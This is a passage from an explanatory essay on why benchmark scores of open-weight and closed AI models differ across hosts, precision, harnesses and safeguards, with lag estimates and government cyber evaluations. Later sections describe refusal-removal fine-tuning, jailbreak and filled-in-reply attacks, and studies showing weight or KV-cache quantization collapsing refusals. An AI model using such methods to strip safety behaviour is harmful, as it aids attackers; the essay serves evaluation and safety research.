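Small faults also add up over a long task. If a deployment garbles 1% of its tool calls, the chance that a task with 50 calls contains no garbled call is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The actual loss is usually smaller, because an agent that receives an error message can try again. But a valid call with the wrong date may not produce an error message, and the agent will then continue with the wrong information.

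Long answers make scores harder to reproduce even without tools. As a model writes, the engine stores intermediate results for all previous tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. A bug in the cache may hardly affect a short answer but ruin a long one that keeps referring back to earlier steps. Moonshot AI includes AIME 2025 in its verifier because the benchmark's long answers expose cache bugs and quantization losses that short benchmarks miss.

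The full verifier also has a tool-calling test and SWE-bench. Moonshot has not released SWE-bench with the verifier because it depends on a sandbox, an isolated environment for running the model's code. Outside evaluators can therefore use the verifier to check long answers and individual tool calls, but not to check whether the model can do both over a whole task. Moonshot is looking for lighter agent tests. The complete set of checks took about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers.

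An evaluator can run a public agent benchmark instead, but needs more runs and close control of the harness. With 100 tasks and an average variance of 0.1 per task, a comparison of one run on each side can't reliably distinguish a gap of less than about 9 points from chance. Twelve runs on each side lower that threshold to 2.5 points. Differences in the harness can also produce a gap. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, agent software and token budget. Evaluators should therefore compare a deployment with a reference score from the same agent software and token budget.

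### What to record with a score

The name "Kimi K2 0905" doesn't fully identify what the vLLM tester ran, because Moonshot changed the chat template after the release. A commit, which identifies one exact state of a set of files, distinguishes the old release from the repaired one. Other details can matter as much. The table lists what a later evaluator needs, and whether the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for it in its guidance.

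| Item | What to write down | In the network's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Source and commit of the weight files | Yes, as the model version |
| Precision | Number formats of weights and activations | Yes, as a known serving detail |
| Engine version | Software, version and hardware | Not by name |
| Template version | Commit of the chat template and any local changes | Not by name |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p and reasoning effort | Yes |
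| Output limit | Maximum tokens requested, and the host's own limit | Only under general inference settings |
| Host | Exact endpoint, and any router used | Yes |
| Date | When the runs started and ended | Only as a timestamp in the glossary |
| Runs | Number of runs and how the evaluator combined them | Yes |
| Error policy | Number of retries, treatment of failed requests, and failure rate | Not by name |

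The guidance also calls for the prompts and the exact version of the evaluation code. It would make sense to add the engine and chat template versions, given the GLM-5.2 result and the guidance's warnings about engine bugs and misconfigured chat templates.

Other guidance is more general. ISED asks for the model version, temperature, prompts, confidence intervals, conflicts of interest and enough detail for others to replicate the test, but does not mention the host, engine or precision. The network's document builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. Princeton University researchers quote its warning that prompt format and task conditions can shift results in ways the statistical analysis misses.

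Most published scores come with much less information than any of these documents recommend. Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric for a minimal set of settings, which for ordinary benchmarks was only the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. At least one required setting was missing in 96.5% of the combinations. Where both a developer and an independent evaluator had reported on the same model and benchmark, the independent results included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' results included none. The collection may have missed settings that developers published elsewhere, since some, such as Moonshot, do publish them. But even a result that meets the minimum can lack any information about the engine, precision or template.

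An evaluator who uses a host often has to write "unknown" for these three things. Nobody can then be certain of repeating the measurement, because the host may have changed its software since. The evaluator can still save every request and reply, including the token counts and the reason each reply ended. If a later test of the same endpoint gives a different score, anyone can check these records to see whether the earlier replies were cut off, and can grade both sets again with the same code.

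## Comparing models when hosts differ

A table that lists one score per model invites readers to put every difference down to the weights. To find out how much really comes from the weights, an evaluator can run several models on the same hosts. Suppose three hosts each serve three open models, with these invented scores:

| | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 78 | 70 | 76 |
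| Model B | 76 | 77 | 72 | 75 |
| Model C | 60 | 58 | 53 | 57 |
| Average | 72 | 71 | 65 | 69.3 |

Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, splits the spread of the nine scores into parts. The total spread is the sum of the squared distances from the overall average, which is 782. The models' part uses only their averages and counts each one three times, once per host:

3 × [(76 − 69.3)² + (75 − 69.3)² + (57 − 69.3)²] ≈ 686.

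The same calculation with the hosts' averages gives 86. The remaining 10 is the interaction, which exists because a host can suit one model better than another. For example, A's score drops 10 points from host 1 to host 3, while B's drops only 4.

Models therefore account for 88% of the spread, hosts for 11% and the interaction for 1%. Hosts seem to matter little, but that is mostly because C is so much weaker than the other two. The shares change completely if the evaluator leaves out one model or one host:

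| Scores included | Models | Hosts | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| Without model C | 2% | 85% | 13% |
| Without host 3 | 99% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

None of the scores changed between these rows. The share due to weights depends on which models and hosts the evaluator compares, so no single percentage holds for open models in general.

For someone choosing a model, the differences in points are more useful. C is last on every host, and its best score is 10 points below A's worst, so an evaluator can rule it out without considering hosts. A and B are much closer. A leads by 4 points on host 1 and by 1 on host 2, but B leads by 2 on host 3. If the evaluator tests them on different hosts, the result can range from an 8-point lead for A to a 7-point lead for B.

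Sampling noise also adds to the interaction. With one run of GPQA Diamond per score, each score would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, and noise alone would produce an average interaction of about 12, more than the 10 in the example. B's lead on host 3 could easily be luck. With 16 runs per score, noise would contribute less than 1, and a 2-point lead would be hard to attribute to chance.

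Real tables also have gaps, because few hosts serve every model. If only hosts 2 and 3 offer A, and only hosts 1 and 2 offer B, then A averages 74 and B averages 76.5, even though A scores 1 point higher on host 2, the only one they share. The safest comparison uses only shared hosts. An open model and a closed one usually have no deployment in common, so this kind of analysis cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the hosting.

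### Three fair pairings

Evaluators usually measure a closed model through the service its developer sells, and an open model wherever they happen to run it. Comparing the two is fair only if evaluators choose both deployments by the same rule. At least three rules make sense.

A best-against-best comparison comes closest to comparing weights. It runs each model under the conditions its developer recommends, at its highest effort setting, and gives both the same tools and number of attempts. The open model runs on its reference deployment, not on whichever host happened to score highest.

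A comparison of typical performance compares the answers customers receive from each model. The open model's score is the mean across its hosts, weighted by traffic. The closed model's score is an average over the settings customers use, including any requests the service refuses.

An equal-price comparison sets a cost limit per task and uses the best score each model achieves within that limit on an endpoint available to customers.

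The invented model with four hosts from the discussion of typical scores shows how much the choice matters. Its reference score is 90 and its traffic-weighted mean is 84.9. Its best host scores 89 and charges $3 per million tokens, which is 6 cents per question if the model writes 20,000 tokens for each. Suppose a closed rival charges $15 per million tokens. At high effort it writes 12,000 tokens per question, costs 18 cents and scores 93. At low effort it writes 4,000 tokens, costs 6 cents and scores 85. Its customers use a mixture of settings and get an average score of 90.

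| Pairing | Open model | Closed model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against best | 90 | 93 | Closed model leads by 3 |
| Typical against typical | 84.9 | 90 | Closed model leads by 5.1 |
| Equal price (6 cents per question) | 89 | 85 | Open model leads by 4 |

All three results are correct, but comparisons that mix the rows are not meaningful. Comparing the closed model's best score with the open model's typical score gives a lead of 8.1 points, while comparing the closed model's typical score with the open model's reference score gives a tie.

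### How many months behind

Researchers often express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the number of months since a closed model first reached the level of the best current open one. This lag describes past progress, so estimating how long open models will take to reach today's closed frontier requires a separate forecast.

Epoch AI measured how far open models lag behind the leading models on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not yet significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. The average lag was four months by this definition, but six months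 if the open model's own estimate has to be higher.

The index gives each model a single score, even when Epoch AI's data list several deployments. The data list Kimi K2.5 under its plain name and as served by Fireworks, and GPT-5.4 Pro through OpenAI's API and web app. A reader can't tell from the index whether these deployments differed.

Another 2026 analysis used 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. At the time of the analysis, the lag was 8–10 months on benchmarks with private questions but 4–6 months on public ones. The first model to pass a threshold often had a lucky run, which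 may favour closed models because evaluators tend to test more of them.

CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April 2026. It used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams. The method gives each model i an ability θ_i and each task j a difficulty δ_j, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

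p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)).

CAISI estimated each model's ability by fitting the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, using a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI places DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, while DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggest a lag of only about two months.

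The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only cyber skills, puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks with five attempts each, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks. In the simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier, so its lag there must be longer than the published range. Epoch AI's collection of its research on the subject, *Open-weight models*, puts the cyber lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at 6–7 months.

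The choice of index can affect a comparison as much as the choice of model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Kimi K3 1.2–1.6 months behind the best US models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but 4.4–5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. scaling01 argues that the Intelligence Index gives too much weight to short coding tasks and agent work. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index. CAISI finds GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

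| Estimate | Basis | Where the open models ran | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17-benchmark analysis | 8 private benchmarks | Third-party hosts in several cases | 8–10 |
| 17-benchmark analysis | 9 public benchmarks | Mixed, including developers' own setups | 4–6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capabilities Index | Mixed | 4 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks | CAISI's own cloud servers | 8 |
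| AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | Not on the developers' services | 4–7 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis's index | Not stated | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | Not stated | 4.4–5.3 |

These numbers don't contradict one another, because they use different tests, models and definitions of catching up. None of them measures the weights alone.

### Does bad hosting inflate the gap?

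The 17-benchmark analysis acknowledges a possible bias in its own result. To keep private questions secret, evaluators may test a Chinese open model on a third-party host that promises not to keep data. The analysis lists METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's FrontierMath and the coding benchmark WeirdML as tests run this way. Closed models normally run on their developers' own services. If the third-party hosts serve the open models badly, the lag on private benchmarks will look longer than it is.

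The rival explanation is that developers of open models train for public benchmarks. They may fail to remove all test questions from their training data, or train their models on tasks very similar to the test questions. Their public scores would then be too high, and the lag measured on private tests would be closer to the true one. Epoch AI considers this a plausible reason why open models do worse on private tests.

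How much hosting could add to the lag depends on how fast the closed frontier is moving:

extra months ≈ points lost through hosting / points that closed models gain per month.

On Epoch AI's test of furniture assembly, the best scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, or 5.2 points a month. A host that lowered an open model's score by 5 points there would add about one month to its measured lag. Adding four months, roughly the difference between the private and public estimates, would take a 21-point loss. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5 scored 84.5% in Epoch AI's run, and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months later, scored 95.5% in CAISI's. That is about 1.3 points a month, so a 5-point loss would add almost four months. A modest hosting fault can therefore distort the lag much more on a benchmark that models have nearly mastered than on one where scores are rising quickly.

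The best evidence against hosting as the main cause comes from CAISI. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers and first reproduced the developer's GPQA Diamond score. The model still fell behind on the two tests whose questions are not public:

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | 97 | 92 | +5 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74 | 72 | +2 |
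| GPQA Diamond | Public | 90 | 91 | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 74 | 79 | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 32 | 46 | −14 |
| PortBench | Private | 44 | 60 | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 46 | 63 | −17 |

A third-party host can't have caused these gaps, but a fault in CAISI's own deployment might have, since a correct GPQA score does not rule out broken tool calls. Broken tool calls would probably also have lowered the score on PortBench, which tests rewriting programs in another language and used the same agent software as SWE-bench Verified, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 5 points behind there. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern on CAISI's servers, where it was level with Claude Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond and 19 points behind on PortBench.

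The table doesn't fully support the training explanation either. CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, is public, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro was 14 points behind on it. CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks. Developers may not have trained for this benchmark because few people report it, or open models may be worse at the long and unusual tasks that private benchmarks tend to contain.

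The private and public benchmarks in the 17-benchmark analysis also differ in who ran the tests. Most of the scores for GSM8K and many of those for MMLU, two of its public benchmarks, come from the models' developers. An open model's score is therefore more likely to be a reference score on a public benchmark and a served score on a private one. Some of the private tests are also not equally private for all developers. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and an evaluator who tests a closed model on ARC's puzzles has to send them to a service outside the evaluator's control. Either kind of access could raise closed models' scores and make the lag look longer.

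An experiment could separate these explanations. The evaluator would run one open checkpoint on a third-party host and on the reference deployment, and would write new questions of the same kind and difficulty as those in the public benchmark. Suppose the results were:

| Test | Closed model | Open model, reference deployment | Open model, third-party host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 86 | 85 | 82 |
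| New questions of the same kind | 84 | 78 | 75 |
| Private benchmark | 60 | 50 | 45 |

The usual comparison would show the open model 1 point behind on the public benchmark, using the developer's score, and 15 points behind on the private one, using the host's. Of the 14 extra points, 5 come from hosting, because the private gap shrinks from 15 to 10 on the reference deployment. Another 5 appear to come from training for the public benchmark, because the gap grows from 1 to 6 when the questions are new. The last 4 remain with correct hosting and new questions, so the private benchmark probably tests something the open model is worse at.

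Nobody seems to have published this full set of measurements for a leading model. A benchmark owner with enough chips to run the weights could do the hosting part with existing questions. An owner who can't afford the chips could first test several hosts on a public benchmark with a known reference score, which would at least catch the most obvious faults.

### Closed models are services too

A closed model's score, like an open model's, comes from a deployment, and the developer can include things in that deployment that are not part of the weights.

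Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as "max, w/ fallback", which apparently means that the service handed some tasks to a less capable model. This happened on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, and Moonshot warns that it may have lowered the result. Claude Fable 5 scored 35.0, below the 40.0 of the older Claude Opus 4.8 and the 42.0 of Kimi K3. If the score is the share of tasks solved and every task with a fallback failed, Claude Fable 5 solved 54% of the remaining tasks. If the fallbacks made no difference, it solved 35% of them. The published score fairly describes the service, but it isn't enough to determine which model has the better weights.

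Refusals can change a ranking. On Moonshot's internal coding benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 72.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8, but 10 of Sol's 80 tasks ended in refusals connected to its cyber safeguards. If those tasks counted as zero, Sol averaged 64.8 × 80/70 = 74.1 on the other 70, slightly more than Kimi K3 got on all 80. The 64.8 is the relevant score for a customer who wants help with security work, but not for someone asking which model writes better code. Comparing the 74.1 with Kimi K3's score may not settle that question either, because the refused tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

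Government evaluators did the opposite when they jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber skills. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed US models to measure the most those models can do. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, and the strongest US models reached step 28.5. This compares the models at their best, but ordinary customers can't buy the closed models without those safeguards.

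Software around the model can make a much larger difference. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models. The higher score measures the model and OpenAI's software together, so comparing it with an open model's score from a plain harness would attribute the software's effect to the weights.

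A developer can also sell one closed model as several services. *Inside AI's Need for Speed* describes Ultrafast, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs on Cerebras chips instead of OpenAI's usual hardware. It produces up to 750 tokens per second, compared with 65 on OpenAI's ordinary API. Cerebras timed the two on tasks matched for quality, but no independent tests had confirmed its benchmark results when the service was announced. Until someone runs the same benchmark on both, Sol's usual scores are only an estimate of Ultrafast's.

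Closed services also have faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An evaluator who tested Claude during that time may have recorded too low a score. Outsiders can't run a closed model's weights elsewhere to find such a difference, as they could with an open model, so they can only repeat the test later or wait for the developer to explain.

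### A score from one deployment and a price from another

Open models are often much cheaper than closed ones, so reports tend to give their scores and prices together. This makes sense only if both come from the same endpoint. In the invented market, the reference score is 90 and the lowest price is $1 per million tokens, but the model scores 60 on the host that charges $1.

For open models, AISI's cyber comparison combines skills measured on one deployment with prices from another. It estimates that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI used the developers' prices for the open models, but says in a footnote that it did not run the models on the developers' services and that real costs may differ. A customer of DeepSeek's API may get the same results for $1.19, but AISI didn't test that.

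The $1.19 also depends heavily on DeepSeek's discount for stored text. An agent sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step, and a host can store its earlier calculations and charge less for text it has already processed. CAISI's evaluation from May 2026 lists DeepSeek's price as $1.74 per million new input tokens and $0.0145 per million stored ones. At those prices, 100 million input tokens would cost $1.45 if all of them were stored and $174 if none were. AISI's figure must therefore be based on even lower prices and a discount on nearly every token. On a host with the same basic price but no discount, the DeepSeek run would cost about twice as much as the Claude run.

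The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* also pairs the four-month lag with a large saving, in a headline that ends "at a fraction of the cost". The model with the four-month lag is GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task in AISI's comparison, about 60% less than Claude Opus 4.6 at $15.17. The far larger saving, $0.28 instead of $12.50, came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched an older Claude model and did worse in the simulated attack.

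These costs per task also leave out failures. AISI averaged only over tasks that both models solved every time, and CAISI used a similar rule when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini. Tasks that both models can solve are likely to be the easier ones. If a model costs $6 per attempt and solves a harder task half the time, a solution costs $12 on average, plus the cost of identifying failed attempts. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. This calculation used DeepSeek's advertised prices too, although CAISI had run the model on its own servers.

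An equal-price comparison requires the score, price, storage discount and token count from one endpoint at about the same time. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2 Thinking API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists the cost per task at each of three hosts. Comparing Kimi K2 Thinking with a closed model at equal price also requires its accuracy at those hosts, since a deployment that cuts the model's reasoning short will use fewer tokens and look cheaper.

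## Capability and safety assessments of open weights

Governments test open models for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks. They may want to know what people could do with the weights, which anyone can download, or how a particular service behaves, such as whether a chatbot that runs the model helps customers plan an attack. The same benchmark can help answer both questions, but each requires a different deployment.

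A test of a service should include everything its customers get, such as the host's filters, precision, output limits and default settings. A filter that stops most harmful requests makes the service safer but not the weights, because someone who downloads them doesn't get the filter. OpenAI published a "model card" for gpt-oss instead of its usual "system card" because other companies build the systems around the weights. Some of those companies will have to add safeguards to match the protection in OpenAI's products.

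### What released weights make possible

For the first question, a score from a bad host can only be a minimum:

1. Once weights are public, people can run them on any deployment they can afford. They can also change them through further training.
2. Someone planning an attack has no reason to put up with a faulty deployment if a better one is within reach.
3. So what the release makes possible for this person is the best score they could get out of the weights.
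4. A test on one deployment measures one of the scores they could get, and their best score is at least as high.
5. The test result is therefore a lower bound.

For a given kind of actor k, the quantity of interest is

U_k(w) = max S(w′, d, h),

where the maximum covers every modified copy w′, deployment d and harness h that this actor could obtain, starting from the weights w.

Suppose a model solves 35% of a set of hacking tasks on a host that breaks some of its tool calls. That score is a lower bound, since the host's customers can get at least 35% and someone with a sound deployment may get 55%. A test on a poor host can therefore show that a model has a skill but not that it lacks one. The bound can be too high if a lucky run scores above the model's true best, and it applies only to people who could set up the deployment that the evaluator used. For example, a result from 64 fast chips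 is not a lower bound for someone with one chip.

The best obtainable score can also rise after the release. A better harness written next year will also work with weights released this year. AISI points out that the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, improve its safeguards or withdraw it, but a developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up these options.

Step 1 is less convincing for very large models, because few people can run them well. gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At 4.25 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1,490 gigabytes, so just holding them would require at least 19 such chips. 聯合新聞網's *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6*, a Taiwanese report on a Japanese model ranking, puts the investment at millions to tens of millions of yen, or roughly tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The low end seems too low for that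 much hardware. A score obtained on ideal equipment could therefore reflect a danger that only a few organisations pose.

This is a good objection to using one number for everyone, but an assessor can give a separate number for each kind of actor. The scores in this table are invented:

| Actor's means | What the actor can run | Best score on hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One chip, no outside services | A heavily compressed copy | 30% |
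| An account with a host | The original weights, behind any filters the host uses | 45% |
| Several rented servers | The full model with its refusals removed | 55% |
| Servers, experts and training data | The full model after further training | 70% |

If a government worries about scores above 60%, only the last group matters. The government then needs to know how many such groups exist and whether they could already reach 60% with another model.

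Hosts also weaken the objection, because their customers don't need their own chips. A host can watch for abuse and close accounts, but not every host filters requests. Moonshot AI has some influence over the larger hosts. According to TechInformed, K3's licence requires certain hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with the company. Organisations that run the model only for internal use don't need one.

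Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI assessed what the most capable kind of adversary could do with the weights. The model card describes this adversary as having technical skill, strong training infrastructure, relevant data and a large computing budget. To simulate one, OpenAI trained unreleased copies of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and to perform better in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even these copies stayed below the "High" threshold in the company's own risk framework. Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI adopted 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers called urgent.

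This is much better evidence about the release than a test of the original weights, but it is not a strict upper limit, since someone may find a better training method.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to the biological skills already available in open models. On most tests, at least one other open model came close to the specially trained copy of gpt-oss. On one set of biology questions, the other open models were tested without the web access and special training that the gpt-oss copies had. The other models' scores were therefore lower bounds on their ability, and gpt-oss's advantage was probably smaller than it looked.

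### How government evaluators ran the models

CAISI downloaded the GLM-5.2 weights from Hugging Face and ran them on rented cloud servers with Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips, rather than using an API from Z.ai or another host. It followed the developer's recommendations for temperature, output limit, system prompt and the handling of earlier reasoning. This setup rules out most of the faults that a third-party host could introduce.

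CAISI served the model in 8-bit FP8 instead of the unquantized 16-bit version because a listing on OpenRouter suggested that Z.ai served FP8 too. That makes sense for assessing what Z.ai's customers get. For assessing what the weights make possible, the 16-bit version would have been the safer choice, since anyone with enough chips can run it. The difference is probably small, because CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 with the FP8 version, but neither test involves tools or refusals. CAISI warns that the developers' and hosts' APIs may give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards.

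CAISI had used nearly the same setup for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with H200 and B200 chips and the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced only one published score, on GPQA Diamond.

AISI gives less detail about its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It did not use the developers' services, but it doesn't say whether it used its own servers or other hosts, and it mentions no reproduction check. It believes its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Bad hosting, if there was any, would have lowered the scores further. Either problem would mean that open models lag less in cyber skills than AISI estimates.

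A small token budget can also limit a model's performance. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks. It then repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed models, so the smaller budget probably did not distort the comparison.

Kimi K3 was harder to test. Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, before the weights were released. They ran a limited selection of cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they don't explain. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber skill is less certain than those for other models because it comes from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

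The assessment gives stronger evidence of what K3 can do than of what it can't. K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Its true success rate on that setup could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, but one success shows that the model can do it. On ExploitBench, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. If the tasks are typical, zero successes in 41 tasks suggests a true rate below about 7% on the setup that the institutes tested. The result sets no limit on the success rate someone could get with a better deployment of the released weights.

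AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as the other open models once the weights were public. The two institutes updated their assessment on 12 August, after the release, but still call it preliminary. Neither seems to have published a fuller one since.

### Small faults in long tasks

Because small faults add up over a long task, they matter especially in simulated attacks, which can require hundreds of actions. Suppose 2% of an agent's steps fail in a way it can't recover from, and a task takes 30 steps. The chance of getting through without such a failure is

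0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%.

A model that would solve 60% of these tasks on a sound deployment then solves only 33%. On a test with one reply per question, the same fault, ruining 2% of replies, would lower a score of 90% to about 88%. An evaluator who ran that test only a few times could easily miss the drop and then report a badly wrong score for the long tasks.

More generally, if a share f of steps fail and the agent recovers from a share r of these failures, a task of n steps has the success rate

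S_faulty = S_sound × (1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ.

An agent that recovers from three quarters of its failures has an effective failure rate of 0.5% instead of 2%, and its score falls only from 60% to 52%. The table shows what remains of a 60% success rate in other cases:

| Steps that fail irrecoverably | 10-step task | 30-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 57% | 52% | 36% |
| 1% | 54% | 44% | 22% |
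| 2% | 49% | 33% | 8% |
| 5% | 36% | 13% | 0.4% |

The formula assumes that failures occur at random. If they all come from one broken tool that only a tenth of the tasks use, the score can't fall below about 54%, however long the tasks are.

Partial credit, such as the average step reached in the simulated network attack, also reduces the effect. If a model that would otherwise always reach step 17 had a 2% chance of the run ending at each step, it would still reach step 14 on average. The same risk would cut a model's chance of completing all 32 steps by almost half. The real loss could be larger. According to TechInformed, later steps in this attack require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so each gives a faulty deployment more opportunities to fail.

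### Refusals on different deployments

Quantization can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. Most of the recent evidence comes from researchers who quantized small models themselves and tested them before and after.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) checked whether ordinary quality tests would reveal a loss of safety in six models of up to about 7 billion weights, using 51 combinations of model and precision. In nine of them, quality fell by no more than 2 points or rose, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 12 points. A tenth just missed the quality limit. The worst was a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate was 68 points lower than the original's.

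Seven of the nine cases were among the 11 copies made with AWQ and GPTQ, two common methods for producing 4-bit models. The refusal rates of copies in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular on laptops, changed by less than 3 points. The quality scores are somewhat doubtful because they rose by more than 8 points for two of the copies that lost most of their refusals, and rounding the weights is unlikely to have improved those models so much. The finding that refusals can collapse doesn't depend on these scores. A second AI judge relabelled a large sample of the replies and confirmed all ten cases.

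Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found changes in both directions. Kaya compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit copies and fixed the main tests in advance. In one situation, the model received jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals. In the other, the evaluator wrote the first words of a compliant reply, and the model had to continue from there.

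| Model | Harmful replies after a filled-in start, change at 4 bits | Compliance with jailbreaks, change at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 changes were statistically significant. Llama's 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The 8-bit copies showed no significant change.

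Kaya added random errors as large as the rounding errors to test whether any disturbance of the weights would have the same effect. The results moved up and down, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the effect. The effect therefore depends on how each weight was rounded, and knowing the number of bits isn't enough to predict it.

The two studies report different results for Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's AWQ copy refused 23 points less often than the original, while Kaya's standard 4-bit copy complied less often, but an AWQ copy did not. Both results may be correct, because Kadadekar used plain harmful requests, Kaya used jailbreaks, and the copies probably came from different software. In both studies, Q4_K_M changed little. Neither study tested a model close to the size of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and models trained for 4 bits may behave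 differently from models rounded to 4 bits after training.

A host can change refusals without touching the weights at all. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reduced only the precision of the engine's KV cache and sent each model 320 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. The table shows how often the models refused:

| Model | 16-bit cache | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
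|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 36.2% | 38.4% | 35.9% | 6.6% |

An 8-bit cache made almost no difference to refusals, but a 2-bit cache removed most of them. At 3 bits, DeepSeek refused much less often and Llama refused more often. A model damaged this badly may also write nonsense, so fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more useful help for an attacker.

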